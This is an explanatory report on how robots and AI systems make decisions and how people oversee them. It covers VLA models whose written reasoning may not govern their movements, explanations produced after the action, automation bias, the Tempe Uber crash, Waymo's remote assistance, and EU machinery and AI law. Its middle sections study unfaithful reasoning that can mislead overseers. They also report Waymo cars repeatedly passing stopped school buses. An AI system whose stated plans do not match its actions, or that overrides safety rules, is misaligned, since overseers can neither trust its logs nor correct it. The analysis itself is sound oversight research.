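Johns Hopkins University's surgical robot also uses two models, and its corrections are better evidence of its independence than its success rate is. Ji Woong Kim, Juo-Tung Chen and colleagues described it in *SRT-H* (2025). The robot performed a 17-step stage of gallbladder removal, which involved clipping and then cutting a duct and an artery. The researchers used pig organs outside the body, so the robot didn't have to deal with bleeding or breathing.

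The upper model takes in the camera images and produces an instruction in words, either the next step of the operation or a correction, such as moving one arm a little to the left. The lower model turns the instruction into movement. Both learned from human demonstrations, including demonstrations of how to recover from mistakes.

The robot completed the stage on all eight test gallbladders, none of which were in its training data. It corrected itself about six times per operation, for example when its gripper missed the tissue on the first try. Staff still had to change its instruments. Eight out of eight is a good result, but the sample is small. A robot that succeeds 70 per cent of the time would have about a 6 per cent chance of achieving it.

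Surgeons set the order of the 17 steps, so a robot that completed them without error would have been close to following a plan. But when this robot missed, the upper model detected the error from the images and chose the remedy without instruction from a surgeon. An error-free run would have looked more impressive but given less evidence that the robot could correct itself.

### Language models in control of a humanoid

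General-purpose language models can also control robots, although their developers didn't build them for that. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), nine models took turns controlling a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The ten tasks included playing a melody on a toy piano, watering plants and loading a dishwasher.

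Each model practiced a task five times, each time in a new scene, and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then made ten scored attempts in new rooms with different lighting, layouts and details, starting each attempt with a copy of those files.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with 61 successes in 100 attempts. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had 43 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol had 41. Results varied widely by task. Astra succeeded every time at the piano and abacus tasks and at fitting a part onto a cart, and every model walked the robot to its destination every time without disturbing any packages. Those four tasks account for 40 of Astra's successes, which leaves 21 in 60 attempts at the other six. All the models together got five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

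These models had more freedom over their methods than the Mercedes-Benz robot, because they wrote their own code and chose what to remember from practice. But the testers set every goal, and some goals left the models little to choose. In the chess task, the model had to find a move that gave immediate checkmate and make it on the board. Success shows that the model can calculate and handle a chess piece. The laundry task left more choice about what to pick up and how, but every model failed it.

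A success rate therefore measures competence. A welding robot that repeats a fixed movement may succeed nearly every time without deciding anything, while a robot that chooses its own subgoals may fail because it chooses badly. The rate also may not show what people did during the test. When Claude Opus 4.7 programmed a robot dog, it finished every task that any human team had completed the previous August, and it was at least ten times faster on each. Anthropic reports that a researcher approved its commands and each move to the next task.

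Results also depend on how a language model is connected to the robot, so the same model can seem to plan well in one test and very badly in another. Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they had to drive the joints themselves, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that had already learned to move.

According to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), general language models now hold the top two places in its index of robot control, above every system designed for robots. On five benchmarks the company has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80 per cent of the time rose from 25 to 43 per cent in three months.

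### The case for a written plan

Those who favour written plans argue that putting a plan into words keeps planning separate from action. Suppose a nurse tells a ward robot to clear a patient's tray, and its reasoning model writes "pick up the syringe, then the cup". Someone can read this and object before the arm moves, much as JPL's engineers edited Claude's waypoints. If the cup ends up on the floor, investigators can see whether the plan was wrong or the arm failed to carry it out.

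Some evidence suggests that people can use such text to correct a robot. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Michał Zawalski and colleagues in which rewriting the text based on human feedback raised a robot's success on its hardest tasks from 32 to 80 per cent.

The opposing view is that learned models merge planning, risk judgement and the choice of subgoals. A single VLA given the same tray may reach for the syringe first and keep its arm away from the cup of hot tea, but it does both through one calculation, and no part of the network has to correspond to "the plan" or "the risk". Even with a written plan, the model that moves the arm would still have to deal with the risk of a spill, because "Pick up the cup" doesn't specify whether to hold it by the handle or how far to tilt it.

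The two sides also disagree about whether the text controls the robot's movement at all. A model could write a sensible plan and then produce movements that don't depend on it. Researchers can test this by changing the text while keeping the images and the model the same. If the text controls the movement, the robot's behaviour should change to match.

### Changing the words to see if the robot follows

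In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto tested a driving model that wrote out its reasoning and then chose a direction. They found that the model followed its written reasoning even when that reasoning was wrong. When they replaced the reasoning with a passage that didn't fit the scene, the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 100 per cent is perfect, fell from 72.14 to 11.84 per cent. When they kept the model's own reasoning but randomly reversed its direction words, the score fell to 16.80 per cent.

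The text almost completely determined the model's choice of direction, but it had little effect when the model had to draw a path to a target. The path's average error rose from 1.83 metres to only 2.00 with the mismatched passage and 1.88 with the reversed directions.

Trinh and colleagues tested DeepThinkVLA, a model for robot arms that writes a short passage of reasoning before each burst of ten movements. In ten simulated tabletop tasks, they swapped the names of objects in the instructions, so that "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". When the model reasoned from a false instruction, its success rate fell by about 86 percentage points. The researchers then kept the false instruction but inserted the reasoning the model would have written for the true one, and the success rate rose by 47.8 points.

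They ran 600 attempts in each condition and had fixed the analysis of this comparison in advance, so the effect is unlikely to be a fluke. But they had predicted that the correct reasoning would bring the robot to within 5 to 15 points of its normal performance, and it remained 38 points short. When they gave it a true instruction and false reasoning, success fell by 20.8 points, so the robot's behavior depended partly on the instruction and partly on the reasoning.

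Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) at Stanford got a very different result from the same model, DeepThinkVLA. In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, they found every stated intention to grasp or release something in the model's output, then measured how the gripper's fingers moved during the next burst of movement. The fingers moved as stated in 9.0 per cent of cases and the opposite way in 14.9 per cent. In the other 76.1 per cent, they moved by no more than two millimetres.

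Some of the cases where the gripper stayed still may be harmless, because a robot can generate text saying it will grasp a bowl before its arm reaches the bowl. Movements that contradict the text are harder to excuse. When the text called for a release, the gripper closed nearly three times as often as it opened.

Karnik and colleagues also replaced the reasoning in 100 simulated attempts:

| Reasoning the robot received | Tasks completed |
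|---|---|
| Its own | 86% |
| Correct reasoning | 89% |
| Its own, with the intended action reversed | 91% |
| Gibberish | 90% |
| None | 91% |

With only 100 attempts, differences of up to about ten points could be chance. Still, there is no sign that correct reasoning helped more than gibberish. The gripper's commands changed in 19 to 27 per cent of the edited bursts, so the text had some effect, but the changes were not clearly related to what the words meant.

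The two studies are easier to reconcile if DeepThinkVLA uses its text mainly to identify the object it should act on. Trinh and colleagues chose tasks that all share one scene, so the camera can't show which goal is right. When the instruction was false, only the inserted reasoning still named the right object. In the Stanford experiment by Karnik and colleagues, the instruction was always true, so the robot could ignore its reasoning and still succeed. However, Karnik and colleagues saw no drop in success when they put false object names in the reasoning, whereas Trinh and colleagues saw a 20.8-point drop with a true instruction. The choice of tasks may explain this difference, but neither study tests that directly.

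The result for DeepThinkVLA doesn't extend to every model that writes out its reasoning before it acts. Karnik and colleagues ran similar tests on Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model. In one scene it planned to accelerate because the light for traffic going straight was green, although the car was turning left and the left-turn arrow was yellow. When the researchers substituted reasoning that mentioned the arrow, the car slowed towards a stop.

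They then trained a monitor to predict, while Alpamayo was writing, whether its reasoning would be wrong, and to steer it towards better words. The share of correct reasoning, as judged by another AI model, rose from 75.9 to 90.0 per cent. The collision rate fell from 15.33 to 10.67 per cent on 300 difficult simulated drives, but the fall on the full set of 888 drives was not statistically significant. With the same technique, DeepThinkVLA's statements about whether it was holding an object were correct 90.2 per cent of the time, up from 69.3 per cent, but its success rate stayed between 78 and 79 per cent over 1,509 attempts.

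A buyer therefore can't tell from the design alone whether a robot's written plan controls its movements. Alpamayo and DeepThinkVLA both write their reasoning before acting, and a person reading their logs would have no reason to trust one more than the other. The maker has to test each model by changing the written reasoning and checking whether the movements change.

### Explanations that come after the action

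Some models write their explanation only after choosing the action. Lin and colleagues trained their driving model this way, and its F1 score was 74.50 per cent, compared with 72.14 when it reasoned first and 73.49 when it wrote no reasoning. A robot-arm model that acted first completed 69.2 per cent of its tasks, compared with 67.1 per cent when it reasoned first and 62.0 per cent with no reasoning. Lin and colleagues conclude that writing explanations during training improves a model, but that a capable model does better if its actions don't depend on those explanations.

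This gives developers a reason to choose the order that is worse for oversight. If the explanation comes after the action, editing it can't change the action. The explanation may still be accurate, but a hospital that reads "moved left because the corridor was crowded" in a log needs to know whether the model produced that sentence before or after the robot moved.

Other researchers try to make robots follow the plans they write. In one set of tests in *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), the written plans were correct for every familiar task, and most failures came from the movements. A robot might write that it needed to pick up the soup but grasp the cream cheese instead. The paper's system generates several possible sequences of movement, predicts the result of each in a simulator, and has another AI model pick the one that best matches the plan. It did up to 15 per cent better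 than earlier methods on new combinations of skills. This restores some of the separation between plan and action, but it requires a simulator that predicts the real world well enough.

Even when a robot's movement matches its plan, the plan may not have caused the movement. A robot could write "the cup is hot, so I will use the handle" and use the handle only because people always did so in its training examples. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, argue that reasoning should also fit the scene and follow from one step to the next. They rewarded a model for both during training, and in a synthetic test it was 1.6 times as responsive to rare situations as a leading model.

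When a VLA writes no text for researchers to edit, they can alter its internal signals instead. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) describes copying these signals from one run into another with a different instruction or object layout. If the arm then moves toward the target from the first run, the copied signals helped to select it. Such work could eventually show which part of a network selects the target, but a ward manager couldn't use it to check a robot before a shift.

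### Testing the behaviour instead of the software

In a single VLA, then, planning and risk assessment may not exist as separate parts, but testers can still tell them apart by what the robot does. The hospital could set out the same tray twenty times, half the time with a cup of hot tea and half with an empty cup. If the robot gives the cup more room only when it is full, it is responding to the danger of a spill, even though no engineer wrote a rule about tea. If it moves the same way every time, it is probably repeating a learned routine. This method covers only the hazards that the testers thought to include.

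Whether the robot chose its subgoals depends on what people had already settled. If the nurse says "syringe first", she has chosen the order. If she says only "clear the tray", but everyone who demonstrated the task lifted the syringe first, the demonstrators have largely fixed the order without writing it down. If the tray also holds a hearing aid wrapped in a tissue, which no demonstration included, the robot may put it on the bedside table or throw it away. Neither the nurse nor the demonstrators chose between these, so the choice is the robot's in the same sense that pulling over was the Cruise taxi's. Whether the robot's makers can be excused because it learned its behaviour is a separate question. With a two-model robot, the nurse might at least see "discard the tissue" on a screen before the arm moves, though this helps only if someone has checked that the arm does what the screen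 shows.

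## Does a person who approves or assists really decide?

A person can approve a robot's action without really deciding to cause the harm that results. Suppose the ward robot's screen shows "discard the tissue" and the nurse presses "yes", not knowing that there is a hearing aid inside. She agreed to throw away a tissue, but she didn't really decide to throw away a hearing aid. When a robot does something harmful, its owner can sometimes point to an approval like hers, and many people assume that the approval makes the choice a human one.

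To really decide, a person who approves or assists needs to know what the robot is about to do and what is at stake. She also needs the competence to judge it, enough time, and the power to change the outcome. Any one of these can be missing. A nurse with a clear view of the tray has no time if six other robots are waiting for her answer. A new porter may have plenty of time but not know that patients wrap hearing aids in tissues. Someone who knows what is wrong has no power if the arm has already let go of the item.

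JPL's engineers had all four when they edited Claude's waypoints for Perseverance, including pictures that Claude had never seen. Many approvals are less substantial, which may not be clear from the records alone. If a nurse has approved 1,000 plans in a row, either the robot plans well or she has stopped reading them. The hospital could find out which by occasionally showing her a plan it knows is wrong.

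### How automation affects the person watching it

Linda Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments to find out what happens to people as software takes over more of their task. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. The team ranked these degrees by the four functions in Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's model: gathering information, analyzing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Automation counted as greater if it extended to a later function or did more of the same one.

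They ranked the conditions in each experiment and calculated how closely the degree of automation matched each result, on a scale from −1 to 1. A score of 1 means that more automation always went with a higher result, and −1 means that it always went with a lower one. These are four of their six measures:

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the software works | 16 | +0.51 |
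| Performance after it breaks down and the person takes over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation therefore tended to help while it worked and to make things worse when it failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has further to fall.

The effect was strongest when automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions. In the six experiments that included this shift, its correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that choosing actions keeps people aware of the situation, partly because people remember better what they have produced themselves.

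Suppose the hospital's software colours crowded corridors red and a nurse picks each courier robot's route. She learns which lift is slow and where beds pile up after lunch. If the software picks the routes and she only watches, she has less reason to learn any of this. When the software breaks down, she has to direct a dozen robots with little idea of where they are. A nurse who approves routes is closer to watching than to picking, because the software has already chosen them.

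The evidence for the figure of −0.90 is limited. Judging by the results listed for each experiment, only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown. Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students as participants, and none trained people by letting them experience a failure first, which other research suggests can change how they respond. Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that such data can predict how people will perform in complex workplaces. The general pattern is plausible and fairly consistent, but the size of the effect in a hospital or a taxi company is uncertain.

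One of the 18 appears to be an experiment by Li, Wickens and colleagues in which people controlled a simulated robot arm. In the results that Onnasch and colleagues used, more automation always came with better routine performance and lower workload, but poorer awareness.

People can also trust software too much, a tendency called automation bias. It produces errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the software didn't flag it, and errors of commission, in which a person follows bad advice. Both become more likely when the software is usually right, because checking it then seems like wasted effort.

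Automation doesn't always reduce people's awareness. Of the 11 experiments that measured awareness, five found that it fell with more automation, four found no effect and two found that it rose. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) notes that some studies found drivers looked away from the road much more when the automation was on, while others did not.

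In the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, participants given a single option could only accept or reject it, much like someone who reviews a robot's choice. Their good results came mostly from the AI, so we can learn little from them about whether the participants would have caught a bad plan.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test experimental driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over when necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

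The last few seconds went roughly like this:

| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | The car's sensors first detected Herzberg |
| The next four seconds or so | The software classified her as an unknown object, a vehicle and a bicycle, and its prediction of her path kept changing |
| Just over 1 second | The software determined that the car needed to brake hard, but held back the braking |
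| About 1 second | The operator looked up at the road |
| 0.02 seconds | The operator began to steer left, with the car travelling at 39 miles per hour |

Fortune (2019) reports that Uber hadn't programmed the software to recognise jaywalkers, and Herzberg was crossing away from a crosswalk. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that Uber's engineers had also deliberately delayed braking, using a feature called "action suppression" to stop the car from making extreme manoeuvres after false alarms. It blocked any planned braking for one second while the system alerted the operator and handed control back to her. At 39 miles per hour, a car covers about 17 metres in that time.

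The operator had a steering wheel and a brake pedal, so she had more power over her robot than almost anyone else in these cases. She lacked information because she was looking down at the centre console, where she had put her phone. When she looked up, she had about a second left to react, several seconds less than if she had been watching the road.

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It also found that Uber had contributed, partly by assessing safety risks inadequately. Transport Topics' *NTSB Slams Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety Culture* reports that the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, described the actions of both the operator and the driving system as symptoms of an ineffective safety culture. Five months before the crash, Uber had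 cut the number of test drivers in each car from two to one, according to Streetsblog.

Prosecutors charged the operator, who eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment. They brought no criminal case against Uber. *Unsafe at any AUC* uses this case to illustrate the moral crumple zone, but the operator was not simply a scapegoat, since watching the road was her job and she could have done it. Still, people are known to lose attention when they watch a machine that rarely needs help. Uber relied on her attention even though it had removed the colleague who might have noticed that she wasn't looking.

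Uber's engineers had decided in advance that the car should wait a second before braking hard, assuming that the person in the car would be ready to act. She wasn't ready. Her presence made it look as though a human was in control, but she made no choice about Herzberg until it was too late to matter.

After the crash, Uber put two people back in each car and enabled automatic emergency stops, so the car no longer depended on one operator's attention.

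### Remote assistance

Driverless taxis have no operator on board, so any human help comes from a distance. In remote driving, a person steers, accelerates and brakes over a data link. In remote assistance, a person gives information or advice while the car's software keeps driving.

A remote driver needs an almost live picture of the road. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour covers about four metres in that time. A remote assistant can usually take several seconds to answer a question from a stationary car.

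Markey, a Democratic US senator, wrote to seven companies in February 2026 to ask how they use remote staff. All seven refused to say how often their vehicles need help. Only Tesla said its staff can drive a car remotely, at up to 10 miles per hour.

Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, told Markey that its staff can only offer information or advice. If nobody replies to a truck's request, the truck is supposed to make a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the motorway.

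Waymo, the largest American robotaxi service, said in its letter that its remote staff don't watch any car continuously. A car sends a request when it meets an ambiguous situation, and an available worker with the right certification answers it, usually within seconds. The worker then returns to a shared pool and may next get a request from a different car.

Waymo's cars send workers requests that range from checking whether a cabin is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. A car may send a request even when it could confidently proceed, because a second opinion is a useful precaution. It keeps working on the question while it waits, and Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before the worker answers.

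A specialised team in the United States responds to collisions, talks to police and passengers, and arranges towing. After a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, California, it stopped in its lane. A remote worker in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. The child had minor injuries. Koopman thought Cruise's taxi should have done much the same and waited for its remote staff before moving again. But Waymo's letter says its software is designed to pull over after a collision with or without confirmation from staff.

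The same team has one tool that resembles remote driving. If a car stops in a lane of a fast road, a worker can prompt it to move forward at 2 miles per hour, with the steering at a fixed angle, until it is fully on the shoulder. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that nobody had used the tool outside training.

Waymo declined to publish its ratio of workers to vehicles, which it considers confidential. But its letter gives about 70 workers on duty at any time and a fleet of more than 3,000 vehicles, or at least 43 vehicles per worker. At 400,000 paid trips a week, that averages about 34 trips per worker per hour. If every trip produced one 30-second request, each worker would be busy for about 17 minutes of the hour. The real workload could be much lighter or heavier, because Waymo withholds the request rate.

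Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes these helpers as overseeing some 3,000 robotaxis. That description overstates their control. A worker who responds only to requests can help when a car detects that it is uncertain, but can't correct a car that makes a mistake with high confidence, because it may never request help.

About half of Waymo's remote workers are in the Philippines. They hold Philippine driving licences, which Markey objects to because traffic rules differ between countries. Waymo replies that it trains them on local road rules. Markey also worries about signal delays, but the extra delay from working abroad is small for this kind of work. A signal typically takes 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and a worker in the United States, and 250 milliseconds if the worker is abroad, while reading and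 answering the question takes seconds.

### When an answer settles what the car does

All seven companies assured Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. If so, the remote worker's answer is always advice, and the car always makes the decision. Their descriptions of the work suggest that it varies more than this:

| Type of help | What the person does | Does that settle what the vehicle does? |
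|---|---|---|
| Waymo request that the car resolves first | Replies too late, or not at all | No |
| Waymo path suggestion | Proposes a way around an obstacle | Not by itself, because the car can delay or reject it |
| May Mobility approval | Approves a choice the vehicle has proposed, outside its pre-approved behaviour | Partly, because the vehicle can still reject, adjust or delay it |
| Waymo's 2-mile-per-hour tool | Prompts a stopped car to move | Largely |
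| Tesla's remote driving | Drives the car | Yes |

In an example from Waymo, a remote worker gave advice and the car's software decided when it was safe to follow. The worker suggested a path, but the car had detected a cyclist about to enter it and waited for the road to clear before moving.

A car can make this kind of check because it can detect the cyclist itself. When it requests an answer to a factual question, such as whether a traffic light is working, it usually can't determine the answer itself. It then has little basis for rejecting the answer it receives, so the ability to refuse advice is least useful when the car most needs help.

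We can test whether a person decided by changing their answer and holding everything else constant. If the car would have done the same thing anyway, the answer was at most advice. If a "yes" would have kept the car where it was and a "no" would have sent it forward, the answer determined what the car did, whatever the company calls it. The same test distinguished the rules for choosing between routes A and B, but there it was applied to a robot's estimate instead of a person's.

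### The school buses in Austin

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. By December 2025, Texas officials had counted at least 19 times that Waymo's cars had illegally passed a stopped school bus since the start of the school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026).

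Waymo traced some of these to its software. Its cars are designed not to obstruct priority vehicles, which include school buses. A software release Waymo deployed widely in September 2025 changed how the cars predicted what others would do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and "reasoned that it should proceed", according to the recall report Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025).

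The report links 12 traffic citations to this fault and does not mention remote workers when explaining it. Waymo's engineers had given the software two aims, to stay stopped for the bus and to keep out of its way, but a mistaken prediction led the software to put the wrong one first. By the reasoning applied to the Cruise crash, the software's choice was an independent decision about means.

Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November so that they would no longer prioritize moving out of the way over staying stopped. It then filed a recall. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo believed the update was sufficient, so it refused a request from the Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts.

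NHTSA wasn't sure whether Waymo's software or its remote workers decided when a car could proceed past a stopped school bus. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter of 3 December, it asked Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance and the criteria the software or a worker used to make that decision.

The question became more pressing after an incident on East Oltorf Street in Austin on the morning of 12 January 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a school bus picking up students in daylight and clear weather, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it.

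Three other vehicles then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed before a remote worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it also passed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them ordinary passenger vehicles. Nobody was hurt.

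The worker had formally only given advice, but the answer appears to have decided what the car did, because the car had stayed still while four other vehicles went by and moved only after the worker replied. The worker therefore had the power to change the outcome. The worker probably wasn't short of time either, since the car was stationary, although Waymo does measure its remote staff on speed as well as accuracy. The NTSB did not explain in its preliminary account why the worker got it wrong.

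Markey's office asked whether the worker lacked a US driving licence or received outdated information over a slow connection. The worker's location makes the first explanation less likely, because Markey's complaint about licences concerned Waymo's overseas staff. A short delay wouldn't explain the error, because the bus was still loading students when the car passed it.

The decision to send the car past a school bus was divided between the worker and Waymo's engineers. The worker made the crucial judgement of fact by answering a question about the bus's lights, but the engineers had determined what the car would do with the answer. If the question had been "May I pass this bus?", the worker would have had to think about the children as well. It would be unfair to blame only the worker, because Waymo had designed a system in which one wrong answer could override a correct stop.

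KnowNo's guarantee has the same weakness, because it depends on the person answering correctly. A company can reduce this weakness by asking two people. If each misreads one picture in 100 and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong only once in 10,000 cases. The real rate will be higher, because a picture unclear enough to mislead one worker is likely to mislead the other.

Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports that a Waymo car passed another Austin school bus on 25 March while children were boarding. In November 2026 the regulator opened a new investigation of 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the recall had fixed the problem. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) says that most of the incidents the regulator is examining happened after the update was complete.

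At least one of the later incidents, the January case, involved a human mistake, so a software update that improved only the car's own judgement might not have prevented it. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months.

### The backlog in San Francisco

During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, remote workers couldn't answer quickly enough when Waymo's cars asked for confirmation at unlit traffic lights. The power cut affected 130,000 electricity customers at its peak, and videos showed Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Waymo says that these confirmation requests had worked during smaller power cuts.

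A modest excess of requests can cause long delays. Suppose 70 workers take 30 seconds over each request, so they answer 140 a minute. If 200 arrive every minute, the backlog grows by 60 a minute. After ten minutes, 600 cars are waiting, and a car that joins the queue will wait more than four minutes. Waymo hasn't published the real numbers, but any system with a fixed number of workers will build up a backlog once requests arrive faster than the workers can answer them.

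A worker who eventually tells a car it may cross has approved the crossing, but nobody chose the long wait before it. The wait resulted from Waymo's earlier decision that its cars should request confirmation when uncertain, and from the number of workers on duty to reply. If the car had only given the worker a chance to veto the crossing, it would have crossed when no reply came.

Answering each car's request correctly might not have been enough either. Stanford CIS points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to move particular cars first. That is difficult if they handle each car separately. A worker who sees only one car's cameras and question may give a sensible answer that sends the car to the back of another queue.

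Koopman says in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now require proof that the cars can handle an earthquake. An earthquake could cause the same surge of requests and also damage the network that carries the replies. Waymo says a car that loses its connection can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over, but such a place may be hard to find if the streets are full of other stopped cars.

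Waymo designed its later update to let the cars cross dark junctions more decisively. This should shorten the queue because the cars will send fewer requests, but software will also make more of these choices without a person's answer.

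## How laws and military rules treat machine decisions

Most laws on machines that act without waiting for a person define a kind of machine and give duties to the companies and people involved with it. Few define a machine's decision, so a reader has to infer which of the machine's choices matter from the definition of the machine. The laws differ in what they require a person to do, and in who pays or faces punishment when someone gets hurt. None of the main European, British or American rules makes the machine itself liable.

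### Machinery in the European Union

A courier robot counts as machinery under European law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, sets the safety requirements the robot's manufacturer must meet. The regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a guide for manufacturers. Until then, a directive from 2006 remains in force.

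The regulation defines "autonomous mobile machinery" as mobile machinery with an autonomous mode in which all its essential safety functions work "without permanent interaction of an operator". One such function is stopping before the robot hits someone. The fixed-route, rerouting and task-changing couriers could all meet this definition, because it depends on whether the robot can keep people safe without constant help, regardless of who chose the route or destination.

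bidt points out an oddity in this wording. If the robot's obstacle sensor failed, the robot could no longer guarantee an essential safety function by itself, so it would stop being "autonomous". It would be more natural to say that it had stopped being safe.

A courier robot that shares corridors with patients must have devices that detect people and obstacles. Where relevant, it also needs a supervisor, a person who receives information and alerts remotely. The supervisor doesn't have to watch all the time, but the robot must not be able to run while the supervisory function is off. The supervisor may use that function only to start the robot, stop it or move it to a safe position. A supervisor who noticed the task-changing courier leaving for the operating theatre could use the function to halt it, but not to send it back to Ward 6.

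Under the regulation, the person's role is therefore to intervene when something goes wrong rather than to approve what the robot does. Manufacturers must also try to avoid giving operators monitoring work "that requires lengthy concentration", the kind of monitoring Uber relied on in Tempe.

Stricter limits apply to machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic". The control system of such a machine must not cause it to act "beyond its defined task and movement space", and people must be able to correct the machine at any time. The manufacturer must assess the foreseeable hazards that could arise as the machine's behaviour evolves. Even while the machine is learning, neither it nor its operators may change its settings in a way that could create danger.

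Matthias's imaginary rover, which changes its own rules as it drives, would clearly be self-evolving. It is less clear whether the term covers a robot whose maker trained a neural network before the sale and then froze it. Intertek (2025), a certification company, points out that the regulation gives no technical definition. Intertek thinks the term covers far more than many technologists would assume, so manufacturers of robots with learned models would be unwise to count on an exemption.

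The limit on tasks comes close to a rule about robots that change their goals, but its effect depends on how the manufacturer describes the task. If the courier's task is to complete the delivery that staff have entered, abandoning Ward 6 breaks the rule, but if the task is to transport medicines within the hospital, the trip to the theatre is part of it. The limit might not apply at all to a courier that changed destination because of ordinary hand-written code, since nothing about that courier evolves.

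### Human oversight under the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in the current wording on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. Roughly speaking, an AI system in a physical product is high-risk if the product needs an outside safety assessment and the system is either a safety component or the product itself.

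The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, override the system and stop it safely. But Article 14 doesn't require anyone to approve each action. The amount of oversight must match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use.

The rule is stricter for systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other biometric data. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control. No equivalent rule applies to robots, although a check by a second person might have stopped the Waymo car that drove past the school bus in Austin.

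Article 14 doesn't apply to any robot yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law from July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for AI in a list of sensitive uses and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason is that the technical standards are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards, on quality management.

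The amending law also removed machinery from the AI Act's direct scope. According to a memorandum on the Northern Ireland Assembly's website, the Act would previously have applied its high-risk requirements directly to machinery containing AI. The European Commission must now write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Medical devices stay under the AI Act, so a hospital's surgical robot could be subject to Article 14 while its courier robot falls under a version of that article that the Commission hasn't yet written.

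The AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This requirement may not carry over to machinery. The amending law lists the requirements that the Commission must carry over, but the list mostly covers manufacturers' duties and omits this one. A hospital's obligation to train the nurse who watches its courier robots would then have to come from elsewhere, such as workplace safety law.

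Companies can be fined for breaking the AI Act, but an injured patient cannot get compensation under it. She has to claim under the law on defective products instead.

### What an injured person has to prove

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed this date from 9 December. The previous directive, from 1985, still covers a courier robot that a hospital bought in 2025, so both sets of rules will be in use for years.

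Under the new directive, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Software counts as a product, and courts must consider the effect of any ability a product has to keep learning after it is sold. The injured person doesn't have to show that anyone was careless.

Suppose the rerouting courier takes a quiet corridor, knocks over a patient coming out of a side door and breaks her hip. Both directives require her to prove an injury, a defect in the robot and a causal link between them. The new one makes the last two easier:

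| What she must establish | 1985 directive | New directive |
|---|---|---|
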